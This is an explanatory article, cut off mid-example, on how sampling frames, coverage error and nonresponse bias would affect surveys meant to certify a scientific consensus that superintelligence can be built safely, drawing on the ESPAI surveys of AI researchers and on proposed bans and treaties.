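# Sampling frames and nonresponse in surveys meant to certify AI safety

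## Why would a survey decide whether a superintelligence ban is lifted?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Some researchers fear that nobody could control it and that it might kill everyone, and politicians in the United States and Britain have proposed laws against building it. The best-known call for a ban would let it end once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe. A survey is the obvious way to find out whether they agree. But invitation lists for surveys of AI researchers leave out part of the field, and most people invited never answer. In the large surveys of machine learning authors, about 15 to 20 percent of those invited have taken part.

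The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until two conditions hold. The first is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the second is strong support from the public. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, soon counted more than 50,000 signatures, and the campaign group PauseAI has since put the number above 110,000.

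FLI already had a way to measure the second condition. It published a national poll alongside the Statement, in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Hardin gave no comparable figure for scientists.

### Who would judge the consensus?

The Statement is one sentence long and does not specify who decides that consensus exists, whose agreement counts, or how much agreement is enough.

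The Statement's vagueness drew immediate criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* recounts the argument between Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, and several of the Statement's defenders. Ball objected that any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. The exit clause bothered him most. He would have let a plain "we shouldn't do this ever" pass without comment, but "until proven safe" seemed to him to threaten existing research. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, likewise saw it as a way to make a widely held opinion visible, with the detailed policy to follow.

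That is a reasonable defense of a petition, but it helps less once somebody wants the ban lifted. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, includes the argument that neither condition can be cleanly met, so the ban becomes permanent unless its opponents persuade everyone to waive the conditions. In the press release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's reading is correct only if someone can turn "broad scientific consensus" into a test that a safe technology could pass.

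*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt large training runs and some research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about superintelligence. They do not set a definite test for lifting the restrictions, and they write that the exact details "remain open to debate". The conditions "may include" an established consensus that alignment methods, which aim to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, work on superintelligence. They also mention a years-long record of solved alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

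The full 2025 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty of unlimited duration. Amendments take effect by consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The consensus with legal force is therefore between governments, and agreement among scientists would matter insofar as it influenced those governments.

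Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. Finke considered letting a council of experts decide when to end an AI treaty, but saw why governments might refuse. A government could weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would then see the council's decision as a loss of sovereignty. Finke eventually recommended giving a new organization five years to propose conditions for ending the treaty, subject to the member states' approval. If the states could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

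Legislators have mostly kept the decision to lift a ban for themselves or left it out of their bills. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both of the Statement's conditions in the draft of a U.S. Senate bill (2026) against new AI data centers. Yet according to the bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the moratorium ends only when Congress passes a law that expressly terminates it. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with no stated way to lift it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described the ban as permanent. A new federal agency would enforce it, advised by a board of AI experts. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that month to prohibit developing and operating superintelligence. More than 70 members of Parliament asked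 the prime minister to back it, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

*SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?* (Bhatti, 2025) reports that Tegmark favored another approach in a 2025 debate with Ball. It would be similar to drug approval, with a company submitting quantitative evidence of safety and independent experts with no financial stake reviewing it. The decision would require approval from a panel, which could give it while much of the field still disagreed.

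In most of these schemes, governments or an agency make the final decision, and scientists' opinion is used as evidence. A *certifying survey* is a survey whose result someone puts forward as evidence that the consensus condition has been met. Nobody has written one into a treaty or a bill, but it is a natural candidate because "broad" is a claim about a proportion, and surveys estimate proportions. The other candidates are reviews of the published literature, signed statements, and assessment panels like the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal addressed to a leading machine learning conference, uses the IPCC's history as a model. One advantage of a survey over signatures is that the surveyor knows how many people were asked. A surveyor who sends 1,000 invitations can count how many went unanswered, but nobody knows how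 many people read the Statement and decided against signing.

Finke suggests a survey as a first step. It would ask AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which methods against those risks look most promising. Finke expects that a survey run now would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

The wording of the question would matter too. The Statement's condition is that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which depends on how companies and governments behave as well as on the science. Scher and colleagues mean a consensus only on whether the methods work. A researcher could believe that good methods exist but doubt that the companies in the race would take the time to use them. That researcher would answer yes to a question about the methods and no to one about the Statement's condition.

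### The basic terms, in one example

The *target population* is everyone whose opinion the survey is supposed to represent. A certifying survey could target groups of very different sizes. In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000 people and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, while millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Suppose a government chooses the 5,000 company staff and wants to know how many of them think superintelligence can now be built safely.

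The *sampling frame* is the list from which the surveyor draws the people to invite. One plausible frame here is the contributor lists in companies' technical reports, which Scher and colleagues used for their estimate. They found 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and enough in four other reports to bring the total to 2,708. Anthropic and xAI had published too little to count.

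A survey drawn from those lists would therefore miss the staff of two major developers. This is *coverage error*, which arises when the sampling frame differs from the target population. More replies from the same list would not correct it. Suppose 75 percent of the people on the list think superintelligence can be built safely, compared with 60 percent of those missing from it. Even if everyone on the list answered, the survey would show 75 percent, while the true figure for all 5,000 people would be about two-thirds.

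The surveyor picks 1,000 names from the list at random and writes to them. One hundred have left the industry, leaving 900 eligible people. Of these, 720 never take the survey, which is called *unit nonresponse*. The other 180 start it, but 30 of them skip the safety question or quit before reaching it, which is called *item nonresponse*. The *response rate* is the share of eligible invited people who answer, and it depends on how the surveyor counts. It is 20 percent if the surveyor divides 180 by 900, and 18 percent if the people who left the industry stay in the denominator. For the safety question, which is the one the government cares about, it is just under 17 percent, because only 150 of the 900 answered.

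Of the 150 people who answer that question, 135 say superintelligence can be built safely, so the headline figure is 90 percent. The first row of the table below would be unknown with real data, but it can be included here because the example is invented.

| | Yes, it can be built safely | No, it cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people invited | 675 | 225 | 900 |
| Answered the question | 135 | 15 | 150 |
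| Did not answer it | 540 | 210 | 750 |

If everyone had answered, the result would have been 675 out of 900, or 75 percent. *Nonresponse bias* is the difference between the result among those who answered and the result if everyone had answered, here 15 percentage points. It arose because one in five of the confident researchers replied, but only one in fifteen of the doubters did. A low response rate alone does not cause it. If one in six of each group had replied, the surveyor would have had the same 150 answers and, apart from chance variation, the right result.

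The *margin of error* usually reported with a survey covers only the chance involved in randomly drawing names. For a share *p* among *n* answers, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is just under 5 points when *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 150. A press release would report 90 percent, plus or minus 5, and the true 75 percent would lie far outside that range. If the survey went to all 2,708 people on the list and the rates of reply stayed the same, about 400 people would answer and the margin would shrink to about 3 points, but the result would still be 90 percent. The formula applies only if the people who answered are a random selection from everyone on the list, and nonresponse puts that in doubt.

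### Which mistake is dangerous

Until now, people have mostly cited surveys of AI researchers to show that worry about AI is common. Scher and colleagues do this with the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at top AI conferences. In that round, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Critics of this use suspected that people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its future, which would over-represent them among the replies.

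The suspicion is fair, but even if half of the worried respondents were removed, nearly a quarter of those remaining would still be worried. That is enough to argue that governments should pay attention, because showing that a concern is widespread only requires finding many people who hold it.

A certifying survey would be used to support the opposite claim, that doubt is rare, and that claim can be wrong if many doubters don't respond. In the example above, 15 doubters responded and 210 didn't. The government would see one doubter in ten when the true share was one in four, and it might lift the ban as a result. What level of agreement to require is a separate question, but any threshold between 75 and 90 percent would have given the wrong answer here.

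If worried researchers are more likely to respond, as critics of the older surveys suspected, a certifying survey would overstate doubt and keep the ban in place longer than necessary. That would delay medicines and reduce growth, but the surveyor can try again the following year. Lifting the ban by mistake may allow no second attempt, since Scher and colleagues regard a misaligned superintelligence as an irreversible threat.

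People may not respond as they did to earlier surveys, because much more would depend on the result. Finke expects organizations with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition a treaty sets, regardless of the condition's purpose, and others to spend resources on keeping the restrictions even after the danger has passed. A company could urge its confident staff to reply. Researchers who distrust the survey could refuse to take part, which would remove their doubts from the count and raise the measured agreement. If the 15 doubters who answered in the example had also refused, the surveyor would have reported that everyone agreed.

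## How many researchers answered the large surveys?

Nobody has yet run a survey to certify AI safety. The nearest precedents are surveys that asked AI researchers when machines will match human abilities and how bad the consequences could be. Their response rates give a fair idea of how many researchers will answer an unsolicited email about the future of their field.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led ESPAI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds and gives the counts for two surveys by other teams. One, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, was sent in 2019 to people who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The other, the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, was for researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *FAQ*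 (Grace, 2025), a defense of ESPAI's methods, adds a comparison with a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues published the same year.

| Survey | People invited | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 6,323 (target population) | 327 | 5% |
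| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 (working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | not given | 1,580 | not given |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | roughly 100,000 | about 4,250 | 4% |

Two of the invitation figures are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of answers by the response rate. The number of answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is also an estimate, because Grace says only that the survey was 53 percent larger than ESPAI 2023. The Metasurvey's figure of 6,323 is the size of its target population. Some of those people may never have received an invitation, so the 5 percent response rate could understate how willing they were to answer.

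O'Donovan and colleagues collected about 1.5 times as many answers as ESPAI 2023, but only 4 percent of the people they contacted responded, compared with 15 percent for ESPAI. Grace also objects that they chose whom to survey in a way outsiders cannot check, apparently discarded 20 percent of the completed questionnaires, and do not seem to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. Grace runs ESPAI, the survey that looks better in this comparison, but the gap in response rates is probably too wide to be explained by differences in how the teams counted.

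AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the latest ESPAI round, from 2024, but omits the number of people invited. It describes that round as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The number of respondents fell by 43 percent between the two rounds, but that figure alone is not enough to tell whether researchers became less willing to take part or the team invited fewer of them. At the end of October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon", so the opinions were at least ten months old before the public could read them.

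In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The article's summary also omits how many people were invited and what share answered. "Questioned" is ambiguous, because a surveyor questions everyone invited but learns the opinions only of those who reply. More than half of those who replied is a much weaker finding than more than half of those invited, and a reader would need the invitation list and the response rate to know how much weaker.

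### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

The 2023 round of ESPAI is the best documented of these surveys, and its organizers spent a lot of money and effort on getting answers. They listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, then found 20,066 email addresses in those papers and other sources.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team put the addresses in random order and set aside the first 2,006 for a pilot. Half of that group, 1,003 people, would be offered payment, and the other half would not. Before sending any invitations, the team announced the survey to the pilot groups on October 5 and to everyone else on October 10. The team invited questions in the announcement and discussed the survey with researchers who wrote back with concerns.

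The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people would be less likely to accept or refuse because of their opinions. Recipients could still have guessed more about the survey, because the emails included some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds of ESPAI, which had received plenty of press coverage.

The pilot ran from October 11 to October 15. People in the paid group could take $50 or give it to charity. Grace and colleagues estimate that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment was equivalent to nearly $190 an hour. They describe response in the paid group as "substantially higher" but don't give the two rates. With about 1,000 people in each group and rates somewhere near 12 percent, a gap of 3 points would be larger than chance usually produces. But a gap of 3 points would have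 very different implications from a gap of 15 for anyone budgeting a certifying survey.

The pilot was also short. After four days the team offered the reward to everyone, which was fair to the unpaid group but ended the experiment. Some of the paid researchers who answered in those four days might have answered later anyway, after a few more reminders. In that case the reward sped up some responses as well as producing extra ones, and nobody can separate the two effects once both groups have the same offer. The experiment could in principle also have tested whether people who need $50 to answer think differently from those who answer for nothing. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference between the opinions of paid and unpaid respondents would have suggested that they do.

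On October 15 the team wrote to the other 18,000 or so addresses, now offering $50. It sent reminders on October 17, 20, 22 and 23, and closed the survey on October 24. The pilot groups got five reminders. Most invited researchers had nine days to respond, whereas the 2022 round had run for more than seven weeks. The rewards cost about $100,000, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed. That left 18,459 working addresses, and this is what happened at them:

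| | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the survey | 15,189 | 82.3% |
| Opened it but answered nothing | 492 | 2.7% |
| Answered something but did not finish | 128 | 0.7% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% |

Of the 15,681 people who did not answer, 97 percent never opened the survey. Some of them must have read the email and decided against it. Others were traveling, had abandoned an old university account or never saw the message because a spam filter caught it. The counts do not separate these groups.

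Response rates also treat a researcher who refuses because of the questions the same as one who is on holiday, although the refusal is far more likely to be related to the researcher's opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that he read the questions and declined.

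### What counts as a response

The published response rate of 15 percent depends on who counts as having responded and who counts as having been asked. Other reasonable definitions give rates as low as 12 percent.

| Divided by | Everyone who answered a question (2,778) | Only those who finished (2,650) |
|---|---|---|
| Working addresses (18,459) | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| All addresses found (20,066) | 13.8% | 13.2% |
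| All names collected (about 21,800) | 12.7% | 12.2% |

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, defines six standard response rates so that readers can tell which choices a surveyor has made. All six have the same denominator:

*I* + *P* + *N* + *eU*

Here *I* is the number of complete questionnaires, *P* the number of partial ones, and *N* the number of eligible people who did not respond. *U* is the number of cases whose eligibility the surveyor could not establish, and *e* is the share of those cases that the surveyor assumes to be eligible. Response Rates 1, 3 and 5 count only complete questionnaires in the numerator, while 2, 4 and 6 also count partial ones. The rates also differ in their value of *e*. Rates 1 and 2 set it to 1, which treats every uncertain case as an eligible person who did not respond. Rates 3 and 4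 use an estimate, which the surveyor has to justify. Rates 5 and 6 set it to 0, which drops the uncertain cases from the calculation.

If the 1,607 failed addresses count as the uncertain cases, ESPAI's 15.0 percent is Response Rate 6, the most generous of the six definitions. Its Response Rate 1, the strictest, would be 13.2 percent.

Everyone on ESPAI's list had published at one of the six venues in 2022, which was the only requirement, so authors whose email addresses no longer worked were still eligible. Dropping uncertain cases makes more sense in a telephone poll, where a number that nobody ever answers may not belong to a household. For ESPAI, *e* should be close to 1, and 13.8 percent is a better figure than 15.0 for the share of invited authors who answered. The team never invited the roughly 1,700 authors without a known address, so their absence from the results counts as coverage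 error.

AAPOR also expects surveyors to state how much of the questionnaire a person must answer to count as a complete or partial respondent. People who leave very early count as nonrespondents. ESPAI's rule was lenient, counting anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. This leniency made little difference in 2023, because only 128 people started answering and did not finish.

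Counting only finished questionnaires made much more difference in 2022, when 536 of the 738 respondents finished. It lowers that year's response rate from 17 percent to about 12, compared with 14 percent in 2023 by the same method. The published rates suggest that researchers became slightly less willing to take part between the two rounds, while the rates for finished questionnaires suggest the opposite. Neither comparison is wrong, but if a government required a minimum response rate for accepting a survey, it would need to name the formula beforehand. Otherwise, the surveyor could choose one that meets the minimum.

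### Finishing and skipping

In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished the survey, up from 73 percent the year before. "Finished" appears to mean that they saw the last question, not necessarily that they answered all the earlier ones. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two rounds, which may have helped, but the cause of the increase can't be determined from the counts alone.

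People who stayed in the 2023 survey rarely skipped questions. Grace and colleagues found that, on average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. That average excludes questions about the respondents themselves, free-text questions and questions shown only to certain people because of an earlier answer. Of the remaining questions, the most skipped was about how many years until machines can do the job of an AI researcher, and 90 percent still answered it. Everyone who saw the question on whether human-level AI would be good or bad for humanity answered it, probably because the software required an answer.

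Many of the results rest on a fraction of the 2,778 respondents because the survey's software showed most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of them, to cover more topics without making the questionnaire longer. Only 774 people, for example, gave dates for the automation of all jobs. Some readers have mistakenly taken these smaller counts to mean that far more people skipped questions. A random subset has a larger margin of error than the full group would have had, but it isn't biased toward any opinion. A certifying survey with one decisive question would have no reason to use subsets and could ask everybody.

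The survey asked for the probability that AI would reach various milestones by various dates, and the team discarded about 1,350 of the 17,793 answers, or 8 percent, as unusable. Some respondents gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later, which is impossible, and others left out a number or entered something that was not one. This loss is larger than the loss from people skipping the average question, and it is not counted in the response rate or the completion rate. A yes-or-no question would avoid most of it, but a certifying survey that asked for the probability of a catastrophe would have to plan for it.

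In the 2023 survey, 15.0 percent of researchers with working addresses responded, 95 percent of respondents reached the end, and about 96 percent of those would have answered a question there. Multiplying these rates gives 13.7 percent of the researchers with working addresses. The same calculation for 2022 gives 11 or 12 percent, depending on how many people skipped the question.

### Is 15 percent normal?

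Grace argues that ESPAI's response rate was not low. The main evidence is Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26 percent. Rates tended to be lower for surveys with longer invitation lists, and the expected rate was roughly 10 percent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Scientists and other specialized groups also often respond less than others. By comparison, ESPAI's 15 percent is rather good for a survey of 20,000 researchers.

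The defense depends on the length of the list, since 15 percent is well below Hamilton's overall median. In the surveys of AI researchers, excluding the Metasurvey, the response rate does fall steadily from 22 percent to 4 percent as the number of people invited rises from 1,634 to roughly 100,000. But the lists also grew over the years, so the decline could equally reflect researchers getting tired of surveys about AI.

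Grace and colleagues are slightly inconsistent in comparing ESPAI with Hamilton's figures. They count all 20,066 addresses to place it among surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, but calculate its 15 percent response rate from only the 18,459 addresses that worked. Counting all the addresses lowers the rate to 13.8 percent, which is still above Hamilton's 10 percent.

A more serious weakness of this benchmark is that a long list does not itself put people off, because recipients don't know how many others got the same email. Surveyors with 20,000 names probably do worse because they tend to know less about the people they write to and make less effort with each. The ESPAI team made more effort than that, so a fairer benchmark would be other surveys that paid $50 for 15 minutes and sent four reminders. Compared with those, 15 percent might look disappointing. Hamilton's analysis was also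 twenty years old when ESPAI went out in 2023, and researchers' inboxes had changed a good deal since.

Still, the defense is probably right that a 15 percent response rate is ordinary for this kind of survey. Among the surveys of AI researchers in the table, only the smaller and earlier ones had clearly higher rates.

An ordinary response rate does not make the result accurate. Hamilton's benchmark measures how many people replied to 199 surveys, not what everyone else would have answered. Many of those surveys could have been badly biased, and a new survey with a similar response rate could be biased in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

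In the earlier invented example, the same 150 answers could give an estimate that was right or 15 points off, depending on who sent them. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the people who did not answer. Grace and colleagues looked for such evidence by using public information to compare several hundred respondents with several hundred nonrespondents.

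## Who is on the invitation list, and who is missing?

ESPAI's 2023 invitation list consisted of recent authors from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). This is a sensible way to find machine learning researchers, but it is less clear that it finds the people best placed to judge whether superintelligence would be safe.

### What a list of authors measures

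To build such a list, a surveyor collects the authors' names from a year of papers and merges the duplicates, so that each person gets one invitation regardless of how many papers they wrote. Many people publish at more than one venue. Those who opened the 2023 survey had published at an average of 1.3 of the six venues.

AI Impacts prefers a publication rule to selecting people by their apparent expertise or letting a survey spread by word of mouth. Under that rule, anyone can check whether a name belongs on the list. In a certifying survey, this would make it harder for people who disliked the result to accuse the surveyor of picking friends.

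The rule also gives every co-author the same weight. A first-year student who ran some experiments for one paper counts as much as the chief scientist of a large laboratory. A paper with 20 authors can add 20 names to the list, while a theorist working alone adds one, so fields with big teams receive more invitations.

The field has also grown so fast that many authors must be fairly new to it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,206 papers at the five conferences in 2014 (when IJCAI did not meet) and 12,026 in 2024. The median ESPAI respondent had worked in their main area of AI for only five years.

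Giving senior researchers more weight in the 2023 survey would probably have changed the main results little. Grace and colleagues found that 58 percent of all respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The share was 56 percent among those with more than 10,000 citations. Time in the field mattered more, and the share fell to 48 percent among those with at least 20 years of it. But these were general expectations about advanced AI, and students and experienced researchers might disagree much more about whether a particular safety method works.

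A one-year list also favors people who publish often. Suppose a researcher has a chance *q* of publishing at the six venues in any given year, and the years are independent. The chance of being on a list that covers *w* years is:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*w*</sup>

Someone with a 33 percent chance of being on a one-year list has a 70 percent chance of being on a three-year list. But the three-year list would include more old addresses and more people who have left the field.

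### Whom the list leaves out

The most obvious gap is the staff of frontier companies. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, posted a study of all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news article (许, 2026), reports that more than half of these companies had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and only eight had led five or more papers.

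That figure understates how many OpenAI staff publish research. ESPAI requires only one paper, in any author position, and far more than eight people at OpenAI could qualify on that basis. Ioannidis also left out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer because peer review can take months or years. But those would not put anyone on ESPAI's list.

The study excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta because they are public companies, but they still publish a great deal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Google and Microsoft each produced more of these papers than any university. An invitation list drawn from paper authors therefore covers the frontier companies unevenly, and a researcher at Google probably has a much better chance of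 being invited than one at a more secretive company.

Coverage may also be getting worse. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the share of papers at top AI conferences with funding from large technology companies fell after 2020, to 9 percent in 2022. The paper suggests that companies are moving to cheaper and faster ways of publishing, but cautions that less funding does not necessarily mean fewer company researchers. In June 2026, The Information described frontier companies as cutting back on published research.

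Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems. Outside researchers would have to judge the safety of these systems without those facts, and employees who know them may never receive the survey.

Some company researchers do publish, but at other conferences. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found an industry author on 28 percent of natural language processing papers, and on more than a third of those at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. EMNLP isn't among ESPAI's six venues, so a company researcher who studies language models and publishes only there wouldn't be invited.

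Safety researchers have a similar problem. Much of their work appears on company websites, on discussion sites such as the Alignment Forum, or on arXiv, where papers can be posted without peer review. Anyone who publishes only in those places is missing from the list. Yet this research bears directly on the certifying question, and much of it happens inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release.

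Safety researchers who are on the list are heavily outnumbered. AI Impacts uses this to defend ESPAI, arguing that so small a group cannot have pushed the results far toward worry. In a survey meant to certify safety, their small share would be a weakness. Suppose safety specialists are 5 percent of the list and only 20 percent of them think superintelligence can be built safely, while 90 percent of everyone else thinks it can. The survey would report 86.5 percent agreement, and few readers would guess from that figure that 80 percent of the specialists disagreed.

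The Statement on Superintelligence also requires control, which people outside machine learning have studied for a long time. Computer security specialists study how attackers break into systems and how programs escape the limits placed on them. Control engineers and system safety specialists work out how to keep aircraft or power plants from failing dangerously. These groups mostly publish at their own conferences, such as the USENIX Security Symposium. They are used to machines whose designers understand the parts, so their methods may not carry over to a system that learned its behavior from data. Even so, it would be odd to ask 20,000 people whether a system is controllable and leave out most of those who study control.

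Compared with these gaps, missing email addresses are a small problem. Coverage error can be written as:

coverage error = *m* × (*L* − *M*)

Here *m* is the share of the target population missing from the list, *L* is the result among people on it, and *M* is the result among the missing. ESPAI's organizers found no address for about 8 percent of authors. These may include many people who recently changed jobs, perhaps to join a frontier company, so their opinions could well differ from those of people on the list. But a 20-point difference would shift the result by only 1.6 points. If half of the target population were missing, the same difference would shift it by 10 points.

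### 1,171 signatures and no denominator

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement signed by frontier company employees in July 2026, asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It has 1,171 signatories, more than the number who answered ESPAI in 2022. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as many people with the title "Member of Technical Staff".

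Many of the signatories work close to the most capable systems, so a certifying survey should presumably include them. Some publish at the six venues and would be on an author list anyway. Matching the 1,171 names against a recent year's author list would show how many, and would be an easy and useful test of ESPAI's coverage.

The signatures cannot replace a survey, because nobody knows how many people were eligible to sign. Using the earlier estimate of 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, the share who signed would be 23 percent. But the signatories also include people such as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and OpenAI alone has about 4,500 employees. If 20,000 people were eligible, the share would be 6 percent. The number of signatures also changed over time, and *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 37 fewer names on July 28.

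As with the Statement on Superintelligence, nobody knows how many people declined to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so even an exact count of eligible employees would not give a response rate. Someone who didn't sign may never have heard of it, opposed it, disliked its wording or worried about an employer's reaction.

People can also read more into a signature than the signatory meant. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the signatories as urging the government to slow AI development, but the statement asks for the tools that would make a slowdown possible. An employee could sign it as a precaution while believing that superintelligence can already be built safely, so we can't infer from the signatures how signatories would answer a certifying survey.

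### Does the choice of list change the answer?

ESPAI provides a partial test, because its organizers expanded the invitation list from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 participants who had published at the original venues, NeurIPS or ICML, with those who had published only at the four new ones. The two groups' dates for a 50 percent chance of success differed by less than seven months for 35 of 38 milestones, and by three months for machines outperforming humans at every task. The largest gap was six years, for the automation of all jobs, which respondents as a whole expected to take 93 years.

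This is good evidence that the choice between these venues barely affects forecasts of AI progress. There is less evidence on risk. Grace and colleagues say that the NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample, but they compare only dates in detail. AI Impacts adds that the answers on extinction stayed similar after the list grew. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both years, but the mean fell from 14 percent to 9, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent to 38. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, or the new list may have contributed, and we can't separate these effects using only the overall figures.

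A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced much larger differences between groups. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several kinds of experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They also asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Grace and colleagues give these results:

| Group | Median chance of extinction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
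| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The groups were small, with 88 superforecasters, 15 general existential risk experts and 59 experts across the other two rows. The AI experts' median is uncertain, with an interval wide enough to overlap all the others. But the general existential risk experts' median was more than 12 times the superforecasters', and those two intervals are far apart. If a government allowed a ban to end once the median estimate fell below 1 percent, the superforecasters' median would already have met that condition in 2022, while the existential risk experts' median would have been far above 1 percent.

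These findings are compatible because the six venues publish similar research, often by the same people, whereas Karger's groups came from different professions. Replacing machine learning authors with safety specialists could change the results much more than adding another machine learning conference to the list, which would probably have little effect.

ESPAI's subgroups fit this explanation reasonably well. The median respondent in both industry and academia gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 9 percent among those who had thought a lot about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. Greater knowledge may have made people more worried, or worry may have led them to think about it more. Anyone who proposes to survey only specialists has to consider both possibilities.

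### Four possible lists

Who counts as an expert depends partly on the question. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI. If the only question in a survey meant to certify safety is whether the safety methods work, people who have tested those methods have the best claim to be invited. If the question is whether superintelligence "will be done" safely, people who understand companies and governments also have a claim.

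An invented example shows how much a survey's result could depend on who is invited. Suppose there are 20,000 conference authors, 5,000 frontier company staff and 1,000 safety specialists, that nobody belongs to more than one group, and that everyone invited answers.

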